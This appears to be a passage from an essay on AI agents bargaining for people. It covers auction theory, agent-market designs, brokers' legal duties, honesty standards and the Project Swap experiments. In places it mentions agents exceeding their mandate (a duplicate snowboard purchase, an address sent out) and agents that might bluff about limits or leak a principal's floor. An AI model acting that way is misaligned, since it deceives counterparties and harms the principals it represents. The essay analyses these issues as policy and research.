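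The buyer's formula follows from a trade-off. If 1 stands for $100 and the seller follows her formula, her asks start at $25. When the buyer raises his bid b by a dollar, he also wins the item if her ask lies within that extra dollar, and gains about v − b each time. But he pays 50 cents more in every sale he would have made anyway, which is whenever her ask is between $25 and b. The best bid balances these two effects, so v − b = (b − 25)/2. Solving for b gives the formula in dollars, b = 2v/3 + 8.33.

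The bike seller, with a reservation price of $40, asks $51.67. The buyer, with a limit of $70, bids $55, and they trade at $53.33. If his limit were $60, he would bid $48.33 and there would be no sale, although both could have gained from one. The bid reaches the ask only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's reservation price.

The gap g between value and cost has density 1 − g when it is positive, so the average gain from making every worthwhile sale is the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The two sides trade only when g is at least 1/4, so their average gain is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or 84% of the possible gain. They miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those are the sales with the smallest gains.

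Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules beat this result in the example. Under any workable procedure, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average among the pairs that trade. The average gap is only 1/3 among all the pairs that ought to trade, so the procedure has to exclude some pairs with close values to raise the average.

Two familiar alternatives do worse. The first is a fixed price of $50 that each side can take or leave. Neither side gains by lying, since neither can change the price. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that a suitable fixed price loses at most half the possible gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The second is a broker or platform that controls the sale and maximizes its own profit. In the example, its best policy is to offer the seller v −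 $50 and charge the buyer c + $50. If the buyer would pay $80 and the seller would take $20, the broker pays her $30, charges him $70 and keeps $40. It would block the bike sale, because the surplus there is only $30.

| Rule | When the item changes hands | Share of worthwhile sales | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Value exceeds cost | 100% | 100% |
| Split the difference | Gap of at least $25 | 56% | 84% |
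| Fixed price of $50 | Cost below $50, value above $50 | 50% | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | Gap of at least $50 | 25% | 50% |

Cleverer agents cannot escape the limit, because it already assumes that both sides play as well as possible. The loss arises because each side knows something the other doesn't and can walk away, and extra intelligence changes neither fact. Knowing more about the other side would help. A seller's agent that could work out the most a buyer would pay from his browsing history would close every worthwhile sale, but probably at close to that price, leaving the buyer with little of the gain.

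The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces a sale exactly when one is worthwhile. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a dollar's value to each side stays the same whatever else happens, and find cases where fully efficient trade is possible. For a used bike, where the amounts are small and almost any reservation price is plausible, the original theorem seems a good enough approximation.

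A designer could also make participation compulsory. Some rules produce every worthwhile sale without a subsidy, but under them some people who know their own reservation price would expect to lose by joining. For example, a buyer who barely wants a bike might have to pay a charge and go home without one. A club could perhaps avoid this problem by signing up members before they know what they will want to trade, when each expects to gain on average. It would still have to stop members from leaving when they owed a charge.

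### More buyers and sellers

The loss shrinks quickly when more people trade the same thing. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and all trades happen at one price near where supply meets demand. A buyer gains from bidding less than the item is worth to him only if his bid sets that price. With many traders, his bid is unlikely to set the price, but he still risks missing the trade by bidding low.

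Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, studied a double auction with m buyers and m sellers in which sellers have no reason to misreport. They proved that buyers understate their values by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. In their numerical examples, six traders on each side were enough to realize almost all the gains from trade. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, let both sides misreport and found that the bound on the lost gains shrinks in proportion to 1/m², so it is a hundred times smaller with ten times as many traders.

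Trade reduction, which Preston McAfee published in 1992, removes any reason to misreport. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) sets out the steps. Suppose three buyers would pay $70, $65 and $50 for identical bikes, and three sellers would accept $40, $45 and $48. The operator pairs the highest buyer with the lowest seller and so on, which gives three worthwhile trades with a total surplus of $52. It then cancels the least valuable trade, between the $50 buyer and the $48 seller, and uses their figures as prices. The other two buyers pay $50 each, and the other two sellers receive $48 each. The remaining trades keep $50 of the $52 surplus, and no trader can get a better price by lying, because the prices come from the pair whose trade was cancelled.

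The operator keeps only $4 here, but *SBBA* (2016) points out that the operator's share can be almost the whole gain. If all three buyers would pay $70 and all three sellers would accept $40, the two remaining buyers pay $70, the two remaining sellers receive $40, and the operator keeps $60. The traders gain nothing and might well go back to haggling. *SBBA* offers a different double auction that leaves no money with the operator.

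The choice between auction designs hardly affects the total gain when there are as many buyers as sellers. In simulations with 25 of each, *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (2011) found that every double auction it tested captured more than 99% of the possible gain. When buyers greatly outnumbered sellers, trade reduction did about 5% worse than the best design.

Good rules can make up for poor traders. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which programs bid at random, except that they could never trade at a loss. Their market was nearly as efficient as one with human traders. Aldridge adds that the argument holds only if traders' errors are independent, and a thousand agents built on the same language model may all make the same mistake.

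All of these results require several people to be trading much the same thing at about the same time. Hotel rooms and new phones usually meet that condition. Used bikes differ in size, wear and location, so a buyer often finds only one that fits and has to deal with its seller.

### Swaps without money

One of the designers' best results concerns exchanges without payment. Ana owns a novel, Ben an atlas and Chloe a cookbook. Ana most wants the atlas, Ben the cookbook and Chloe the novel, and each likes their own book second best. No two of them can agree on a swap. Ana would trade her novel for Ben's atlas, for instance, but Ben would rather keep the atlas.

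The top trading cycles algorithm, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 and credited to David Gale, solves the problem in a few steps:

1. Each person points to the owner of the book they most want.
2. The operator looks for a closed loop. Here Ana points to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Ana.
3. Everyone in the loop receives the book they pointed to and leaves.
4. Anyone who remains points again, now only among the books that are left.

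All three get their first choice in one round. Now suppose Ben prefers the novel. Ana and Ben then point at each other and swap, and Chloe keeps her cookbook. Chloe can't do better by claiming to want the atlas, because neither of the others points at her whatever she says. Ana and Ben have no reason to lie either, since each gets their first choice.

The algorithm never leaves anyone with a book they like less than their own, and no other arrangement would help one person without hurting another. According to Aldridge, Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that it is the only mechanism with both of these properties under which people do best by reporting their preferences honestly. Hospitals use similar cycles to exchange kidneys between patients whose own donors are incompatible.

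Honest agents would find the three-way book swap at once, while three agents that haggled in pairs might never find it. The result depends on each person caring only about the book they end up with. When everyone shares the same outcome, such as a meeting time, it is much harder to find rules that make honesty the best strategy, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows.

### Designs for markets of agents

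*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data. This is meant to keep people with better agents or more money from getting everything. In another example, two agents want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for some of the other's currency, which it can then spend on something its user cares about more.

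The standard of fairness is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which an auction passes if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ana values a week in a beach cottage at 70 credits and a week in a city flat at 20, while Ben values them at 50 and 40. If the cottage costs 60 and the flat 30, Ana takes the cottage and keeps 40 credits, and Ben takes the flat and keeps 70. Ana values her cottage and remaining credits at 110 in total, and Ben's flat and remaining credits at 90. Ben values his own share at 110 and Ana's at 90, so neither envies the other.

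Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better, and that people without agents would have no say. A second-price rule would solve only part of the first problem. Credits have no use outside the system, so what a cottage is worth in credits depends on what else will come up for auction this year, and a strong agent will predict that better. The equality would also disappear if rich users could buy extra credits. The proposal allows some exchange with ordinary money and leaves it to regulators to prevent such purchases.

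*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds negotiation rules to the standards that agents already use to communicate. One such standard, Google's Agent2Agent protocol, specifies how agents find and message each other, but not what makes a negotiation valid. Under the added rules, every offer in bargaining must carry a turn number, and nobody can move the deadline. In a sealed auction, only the auctioneer may see a bid before the close, and a digital seal stops the bidder from changing it. A program between the agents checks each message, returns any that break a rule, and flags suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one.

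One experiment tested two small Llama models from Meta, with 30 runs per condition. Two agents had to divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a combined 400 points, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

In free conversation, the smaller model reached agreement in about 97% of runs, after a correction for deals that the software had failed to recognize, and the larger model did so in 93%. With the message rules, both always agreed. But the smaller model's agreements yielded only 75.3% of the maximum in free conversation, 75.8% with the message rules, and 78.2% with the checking program as well, which was barely better than an even split. In the same three conditions, the larger model's agreements yielded 76.1%, 83.5%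 and 82.8%. The checking program made results more consistent but did little to help the agents find the better trade.

The auction test used valuations of $40, $65 and $90 and a second-price rule. With both models, the item went to the bidder with the highest valuation in all 30 runs. The larger model's winning bid was exactly $90 every time, while the smaller model's was $90 only once and ranged from $75 to $100. These errors didn't change the winner because the runner-up was far behind. With a rival at $85, a bid of $75 would have lost. The test is evidence that agents may not bid truthfully even when the rule makes truthful bidding their best strategy. It is weaker evidence of how current agents would behave, because both models are weak by the standards of late 2026. A third task, in which three agents had to share out five jobs, succeeded in only 1 of 24 runs, but its set-up was faulty.

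Aldridge makes the broadest case for new rules. Agents now have the Model Context Protocol for reaching tools and data, x402 for paying and ERC-8004 for proving who they are. None of these standards determines who gets the last hotel room when fifty agents want it, and Aldridge calls this allocation step the missing layer of agent commerce.

It may be missing partly because people's wishes are hard to put into a bid. Suppose someone would pay $500 for a flight and a hotel room together, and nothing for either one alone. If the two are sold in separate auctions, that person can't bid honestly for the flight, because its value depends on whether the hotel bid succeeds. An auction could accept bids on bundles, but ten items make 1,023 possible bundles. Haggling has an advantage here, because an agent has to mention only the combinations that matter to its principal.

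Aldridge's solution is for each agent to report how much its principal cares about a few features, such as price, battery life and sound quality, instead of ranking hundreds of headphones. The mechanism finds the main way in which the products differ, which is usually close to overall quality. It then scores the products and the shoppers on that scale and matches them in order. This makes reporting easier, but it assumes that a product's value is the sum of the values of its features. It also gives each shopper only one product, so it doesn't solve the problem of the flight and the hotel.

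The mechanism also isn't truthful, since a shopper in one simulated sale of ten headphones could gain by misreporting. Across 100 simulated markets, 15.6% of shoppers did worse under the mechanism than they would expect from a random draw, compared with 50.3% under random assignment. But letting shoppers choose in turn did about equally well on a measure that combines efficiency and fairness, and it is easier to explain.

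Even a good mechanism works only if people join it, and a large retailer has little reason to accept rules that remove its advantage. Myerson and Satterthwaite's condition compares taking part with not trading at all, but the retailer could instead post prices or send a strong agent to haggle. Bond markets suggest how haggling can hurt weaker parties. Customers there long had to bargain with one dealer at a time, and Aldridge cites research on American municipal bonds in which the smallest customers paid the largest markups.

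Governments can require participation. After the financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act moved many swaps, a kind of financial contract, onto electronic platforms where customers can ask several dealers for quotes at once. Yet Aldridge reports that customers trading one common type of swap typically contact only a few dealers. Some customers prefer dealers they already know. Dealers are also wary of requests sent to many dealers, because the winner may be the one who misjudged the price.

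## The case for binding agents by a representative's duties

Whether agents haggle or follow designed rules, their principals depend on software that they don't watch. Improving the agents' haggling or the rules doesn't settle who is responsible if the seller's agent sells the bike for $30, reveals her $40 floor or lies about the brakes. On the third view, somebody must answer for how an agent treats its principal and the other side, and the legal duties of brokers and lawyers already provide a model.

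### What a broker owes a client

The standard American account of these duties is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of court-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It covers anyone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. (Lawyers call such a person an agent too.)

If the bike seller hired a human broker, the duty of loyalty would require him to act for her benefit in everything connected with the sale. He could not secretly buy the bike himself, take a payment from the buyer or reveal her $40 minimum. The duty of care would require the competence and diligence that brokers normally show, which would include checking what similar bikes sell for. The duty of obedience would require him to stay within his authority and follow her lawful instructions, so he could not sell the bike for $38 even if nobody would have paid more.

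The seller can waive part of the duty of loyalty, but only if the broker acts in good faith and tells her the material facts. Her consent must also concern a specific deal or a type of act she could reasonably expect. A clause deep in the terms of service that lets the broker favor whomever he likes would probably not count as valid consent.

None of these duties applies to software. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, because only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. If the seller's AI agent reveals the lowest price she will accept, the law treats the agent more like a faulty tool than a disloyal broker. To bind agents by these duties, lawmakers or courts would have to place the duties on a person or firm. The obvious candidate is the company that supplies the agent, since it trains the model and may profit from the sale.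 The company would probably reply that it sold her a product and never agreed to represent her.

### May an agent say that $50 is its limit?

A representative owes the other side much less. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. A lawyer generally doesn't have to volunteer facts that would help the other side, but may not stay silent if doing so would assist a client's fraud.

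The official comment on the rule makes an exception for estimates of price or value and for a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, which by convention are ordinarily not considered statements of material fact. A lawyer for the bike's buyer may therefore write "$50 is my client's limit" when the limit is $70, but may not falsely write that the dealer across town sells a similar bike for $50, because the dealer's price is a fact about the world. In a 2006 opinion, the association's ethics committee applied the same distinction to labor talks. An employer's lawyer may understate how much the employer would concede, but may not claim that a benefit costs $100 per employee knowing that it costs $20.

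The exception rests on the assumption that such talk fools nobody because experienced negotiators discount it. That is doubtful when an AI agent writes to a private seller, who may assume that software just reports the number it was given. When two agents bargain with each other, bluffing achieves nothing if both discount it, and it can prevent a sale if both stick to their bluffs.

Under a ban on bluffing, though, declining to answer can reveal information about a buyer's limit. Suppose everyone knows that buyers' agents never lie about their limits. An agent whose limit really is $50 will say so, and the seller will believe it. An agent that declines to answer therefore reveals that its limit is higher. Agents can avoid this by declining every question about limits, even when a truthful answer would help. But buyers with low limits then lose the chance to make a claim that the seller would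 have believed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes the example of Claude negotiating for one person against an AI agent, possibly another Claude, that represents someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. It should treat instructions from the other agent as information, not commands. It should be courteous if the other agent is, and it may become suspicious if the other agent turns out to be adversarial.

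In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set a stricter standard on honesty than the lawyers do. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone", which rules out even white lies, though Claude may withhold information. The two standards differ on one line when applied to the bike's buyer, whose limit is $70 and whose dealer also charges $70.

| Message to the seller | May a lawyer write it? | Should Claude write it? |
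|---|---|---|
| "I can offer $50." | Yes | Yes |
| "I'd rather not discuss my limit." | Yes | Yes |
| "$50 is my limit." | Ordinarily yes | No |
| "The dealer sells one like it for $50." | No | No |

In the bike sale, the bluff helps the buyer only if the seller believes it. This makes it a weak defense to say that the standard concerns what Claude "sincerely asserts" and that price talk isn't sincere in this sense.

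Askell and Carlsmith also argue that Claude deals with so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. This concern applies to Claude more than to any lawyer. If sellers learn that Claude understates buyers' limits, they won't believe it when a buyer's limit really is $50.

The constitution protects some counterparties more than others. If a shop uses Claude as its sales agent and a customer haggles with Claude directly, the shop is, in Anthropic's terms, the operator and the customer is a user, so both are Claude's principals. The shop may restrict what Claude discusses, but it may not have Claude invent urgency, exploit the customer's emotions or deny being an AI when the customer sincerely asks. If the customer sends an agent instead, neither the customer nor the agent is a user. The general ban on lying still applies, but the specific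 protections for users do not clearly apply.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the October 29, 2026 revision organizes the document around five values so that models can use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and does. Care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant professional norms.

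These values seem to conflict over the $50 bluff. Honesty counts against it, but the professional norm among lawyers permits it. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, may favor it if the buyer has asked for hard bargaining. An example of such a case would help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

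Both documents describe aims, and Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude may fall short of theirs. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A company can also rewrite its document whenever it likes, and a seller whom an agent has deceived probably can't sue over a breach of it. People who want binding duties therefore regard these texts as a useful draft of the duties that still lacks a way to enforce them.

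### A signed mandate

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how agents should negotiate for people (summarized in Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). Two people who knew about the talks told the newspaper that the company wanted to understand how lawyers push a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. The work covers haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and pay negotiations.

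A person close to the company gave more detail on one idea, which is to have the user sign a document confirming the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how often an agent should check in during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment, so this account relies on unnamed sources, and the ideas it describes were still under study.

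Colliander compares the document to a power of attorney. For the bike, it might authorize the agent to sell for at least $40, agree a pickup time and accept payment, but forbid it to give out the home address before the seller approves a sale. That would be a clear improvement on the "Allow Always" button that Matt Robb pressed before Muse sent a buyer his address. But the mandate would need a public part and a private part, so that the buyer's agent could see that the seller's agent has authority to sell without seeing the $40 minimum.

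A signature makes obedience easier to judge, because an auditor can compare what the agent did with what the seller allowed. It is little help in judging care, because an agent that accepts the first offer of $41 has followed its instructions perfectly but still done a poor job.

Frequent check-ins would catch some of these failures, but people stop reading requests that come too often. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this problem in the company's products, where users can choose to always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. In its coding tool, Anthropic added a mode in which Claude shows its whole plan before starting, and the user edits or approves the plan as a whole. A bargaining agent could do the same by proposing to open at $75, go as low as $55 by Friday and ask before going any lower. Anthropic also trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations.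 Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often.

An agent can also be too trusting or too suspicious. One that believes everything will be misled by an invented rival offer, while one that believes nothing will ignore a seller's true statement that she would take less for a pickup today, leaving both principals worse off.

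### A license for agents

American real estate brokers have a duty to seek the best available price, and brokers and financial advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a report on an experiment in which employees' agents traded books, suggests that AI agents may need a similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Colliander draws attention to this proposal.

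An exam suits software in one respect, because an examiner can put an agent through thousands of negotiations and measure how often it goes below a set minimum, reveals a confidential limit or invents a fact. But it is hard to decide which parts of the agent the result covers. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic says an agent's behavior depends on the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use and the environment it runs in. A broker's license can last for years, but an agent's result may no longer apply once a provider changes the model or a shop changes the instructions, which could happen within a month or even a day.

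There is also no common exam yet. Anthropic acknowledges that companies test agents with their own methods, that nobody independently verifies the results, and that no rigorous standard exists for comparing how well agents resist prompt injection (outside text that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its principal). It wants standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to maintain shared tests. A license could also protect large developers from small competitors who can't afford the exam, which is a reason for someone other than the developers to write it.

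Duties toward the other side may make an agent's results only slightly worse for its principal, although a common objection is that principals will refuse to accept that loss. Colliander reports that agents told to be ruthless in Project Swap scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to look after the other participants too. But Project Swap involved books that people were giving away, so little was at stake, and a pay negotiation could turn out differently.

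### Who has to honor a bad deal

In Project Deal, Anthropic's earlier market for employees' belongings, one agent bought its principal a snowboard they already owned. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether that agent exceeded its mandate, which rested only on a short interview. It also asks whether the company that deploys the agent, the company that built the model or the individual who wrote the instructions should bear a loss.

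American law is fairly clear on the narrower question of whether a contract exists. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machine. The snowboard's buyer would therefore probably have to pay, because the seller had no way of knowing about the other snowboard.

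The Act's rule on errors, in section 10, mostly protects people who deal with software themselves. Suppose the bike's buyer types $600 instead of $60 to the seller's agent, and the agent gives him no chance to correct it. He can get out of the deal if he promptly reports the mistake, returns the bike as instructed and has not benefited from it. If his own agent writes $600 instead, this protection probably doesn't apply, because no individual made the mistake. He would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which tends to help when the other side knew or should have known of the error. A seller should notice the error in a $600 offer for a $60 bike, but would have no reason to doubt an offer of $68.

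When software acts for both sides of a deal, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a currency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the program, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules but is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the offer in advance. The drafters of the American act foresaw programs that learn and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to cover them.

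Section 14 also leaves open whether the principal can recover the loss from the provider. A seller who must hand over her bike for $30 has lost at least $10, and the provider's terms will probably limit what she can claim. Courts seem more willing to help the party who dealt with the agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

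EU law has no equivalent of section 14. It requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but national law decides when an agent's message counts as its principal's. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A new directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, includes software, but it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not a bad price. A consumer who buys a snowboard online can usually return it within 14 days if the seller is a shop, but not if the seller is a private person.

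The United Nations commission on trade law proposed a more specific rule in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. Under an optional article, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the party knew, or should have known, that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. This rule would cancel a bike sale at $4 and leave one at $38 standing, which seems about right. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

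### When one company supplies both agents

The buyer and the seller may well use agents from the same company. The Restatement allows one person to represent both sides of a deal if he deals fairly with each, tells each that he also represents the other, and discloses whatever would reasonably affect their decisions, unless they already know it or do not want to know. The buyer's $70 limit would certainly affect the seller's decision, so a broker for both must either reveal the limits or get both clients to agree that he will keep them secret. He can also hardly press one client for a better price on behalf of the other.

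Real estate firms often assign a different salesperson to each side. Law firms face a stricter rule, under which one lawyer's conflict generally extends to the whole firm unless the clients consent. Two copies of Claude in separate conversations, with no shared memory, look more like the two salespeople. The same company trained both, but that doesn't give the seller's copy access to the buyer's limit.

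The company may still have an interest of its own. If it takes 5% of the price, it earns $3.45 from a sale at $69 and $2.05 from one at $41, so it loses five cents for every dollar the buyer's agent saves him. It might also give better models to customers who pay more, or add what an agent learns about its principal to a profile that other agents can read. If both agents use the same model, the buyer's agent can also estimate the seller's floor by considering what it would have written itself with a floor of $40 or $55.

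Using one provider for both sides also has advantages. The provider can hold both agents to the same standard of honesty, so that neither principal suffers for having the more truthful agent. It could even compare the two principals' price limits privately and propose $55. It would then be running a mechanism and no longer representing anyone, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result would apply again. A duty to disclose that it serves both sides and a fee that doesn't depend on the price would remove some of the danger with little downside.

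### Finding out that an agent broke its duty

The most serious problem for this approach is that duties help only if somebody can detect a breach. Suppose the buyer's agent pays $62 for the bike. The buyer would have paid $70, so he is content and never learns that a more diligent agent might have settled at $55. Colliander notes that participants in Project Deal did not notice when a weaker model got them worse deals. Even if this buyer suspected a breach, $7 would be too little for any lawyer to take the case.

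Defenders of the approach reply that agents are much easier to audit than people. A broker's phone call may leave no trace, while an agent's software can record every instruction, message and offer. A simple program could then find a message that gives a limit of $50 when the mandate sets $70, or an outgoing message that contains the seller's floor. A full log would also show whether Muse asked Robb's permission before agreeing to sell his keyboard.

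Auditors can also repeat a negotiation, which nobody can do with a human broker. To test the buyer's agent for loyalty, they could have it negotiate the bike sale 1,000 times with a rival company's agent and 1,000 times with an equally capable agent from its own company, keeping the limits the same. If the buyer paid $55 on average in the first set and $59 in the second, the provider would have to explain the difference. Anthropic used a similar method in Project Swap, re-running each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This is a strong reply because divided loyalty is hard to prove in a human.

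Enforcing these duties depends on who can see the agents' logs. The provider holds the logs, but it also has the most to lose if a breach is found. The logs contain addresses, price limits and the other side's messages, so neither principal should receive the full record. An outside auditor would need a right of access and a duty of confidentiality. Because a log shows what an agent wrote, the auditor could tell whether it lied about a price limit, but not always why it accepted a particular price.

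Repeated tests also reveal an average bias without identifying the people who lost money because of it. Such evidence is more useful to a regulator or licensing body, which can fine a provider or order it to repay all its customers, than to a single buyer in court. Neither these bodies nor a buyer can do much about a person who runs a freely available model at home and instructs it to lie. No provider keeps a log of that negotiation, and the other side can rely only on the messages it received and the ordinary law of fraud.

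## Do agents know what the people they represent want?

Haggling, designed rules and a representative's duties all depend on the agent knowing what its principal wants. Most experiments make this easy. Liang and Xu wrote the payoff formulas into their agents' prompts, and the software in the chip-trading game had the exact value of each chip. Someone selling a bike has no such formula to give their agent, and has probably never thought about much of what it would contain.

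In her short interview, the bike seller set her floor at $40 and said that she prefers a pickup today, but not how much that matters to her. Suppose the buyer's agent offers her a choice of $58 on Saturday or $50 today. Her agent guesses that a pickup today is worth about $5 to her, so it turns down the $50 and haggles the Saturday price up to $62. But a pickup today is actually worth $15 to her, so she would have accepted as little as $25 for a pickup today. The Saturday deal leaves her $22 better off, $3 less than she would have gained by taking the $50. The buyer also does worse, gaining $8 instead of the $15 he would have gained today.

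The answer to one question, "How much less would you take to have it gone today?", would have changed which deal was best. But an interviewer can't ask every such question, and people don't always use the interview to explain their trade-offs. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, one participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent that bought its principal a second snowboard presumably had no information about the first.

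### Five minutes to learn a reader's taste

Project Swap measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation with a real person. Colliander reports that 201 Anthropic employees in six offices swapped books through agents in September 2026. Each employee brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and agreed on swaps on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

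Each participant also ranked ten books by interest, so that Anthropic could score how well the agents represented them. When the books were compared two at a time, agents preferred the same book as their participant in 61% of pairs. A typical agent got about 27 of the 45 pairs right, while random guessing would get 22 or 23.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It may be, since taste in books is hard to explain even to a friend, but an agent choosing between two of these books would still pick the wrong one almost two times in five. Such mistakes do little harm if the agent confuses someone's fourth and fifth choices, but could ruin the swap if it confuses the first and ninth.

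凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times, says the employees gave their agents a ranked list before trading began. Anthropic mentions the ranking only as a way to score the agents. Anthropic's version is more plausible, because agents that had the list would be unlikely to get 39% of the pairs wrong.

The agents traded well. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their principals, and less because of how they traded. This is probably the experiment's most important result. Much of the debate about agents concerns bluffing, patience and skill, but here, interviewing the principals better would apparently have helped more than improving the agents' haggling. Bargaining over price may differ somewhat, since a seller's agent can at least assume that the seller prefers more money to less.

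On a scale from 0 to 1, the half of the agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher than the half told to look after the other participants as well. Using the more powerful Opus instead of Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, raised the score by roughly 0.12, about six times as much. If the scale ran evenly from a person's tenth choice to their first, ruthlessness would improve the result by about a fifth of a place in that person's ranking, and the stronger model would improve it by about one place. These comparisons come from the repeated runs, because a single session of swaps would be weak evidence for differences this small.

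The stronger model, Opus, may have helped so much because it learned more from the same few remarks, which would fit with missing information being the main problem. For example, someone who mentions enjoying a long Russian novel also reveals something about their patience with long books. But Opus may also simply be better at trading.

Ruthlessness probably achieved so little because a good swap depends on finding two people who want each other's books, and pressure doesn't help with that. Some cooperative agents even accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网. Principals have their own views on whether an agent should be that generous. An employee may be glad to help a colleague by giving away a paperback, but would probably not want an agent to give up part of a raise. The experimenters decided how generous the agents in this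 study should be, but a commercial agent would have to ask its principal.

### Fewer and better questions

Auction designers worked on preference elicitation, or finding out what a principal wants, long before chatbots existed. Their hardest case is an auction for bundles, where just six items can form 63 different bundles to bid on. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a proxy, an agent that questions its principal and bids for them.

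The proxy can ask what its principal would pay for a particular bundle. It can also name prices and ask whether the principal would prefer another bundle to the proposed one at those prices. The language-model version can also ask open questions, such as what the items are for.

The answers become a bid that lists bundles and their values, and the bidder wins at most one bundle. An unlisted bundle counts as worth the same as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. Someone who wants a flight and a hotel room only as a pair needs to list only that pair.

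An older kind of proxy, which doesn't use a language model, builds the list by removing items from a bundle one at a time. Suppose a bidder would pay $300 for a bundle of a tablet, a compatible drawing pencil and headphones. The proxy asks what the bundle is worth without the headphones, and the answer is still $300, so it drops them. Without the pencil the value falls to $250, and without the tablet it falls to zero, so the proxy keeps both. It has asked four questions about value to write one line of the list, "tablet and pencil, $300".

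The auction then runs in rounds. The auctioneer collects the lists, finds the division of the items with the highest total value, and sets prices. Each proxy finds out whether its principal is satisfied at those prices and revises its list if not. If everyone knows their own values and answers honestly, the auction ends with the most valuable division possible.

A language model can shorten this process by guessing. If the bidder explains that the tablet is for a daughter who draws and already owns headphones, the model can estimate values for bundles the bidder was never asked about. It bids only 75% of each estimate to reduce the risk that a wrong guess makes the bidder overpay.

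Suppose the model estimates that the tablet alone is worth $240 to the bidder and therefore bids $180, while a rival's proxy bids $200, which is what the tablet is worth to her. The rival would get the tablet. The bidder's proxy then asks him whether he is happy to go without a tablet priced at $180. He says no and gives his real value of $250, so in the next round the tablet goes to him, since he values it $50 more than the rival does.

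Huang and colleagues tested the proxies in nine auctions, each with three bidders competing for six items, which were electronics, jams and chutneys, or scooters and bikes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the language-model proxies and the bidders. The table shows how many exchanges between bidder and proxy it took to reach 75% of the highest possible total value.

| Proxy | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
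| Older method without a language model | About 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also estimates missing values | 4 |
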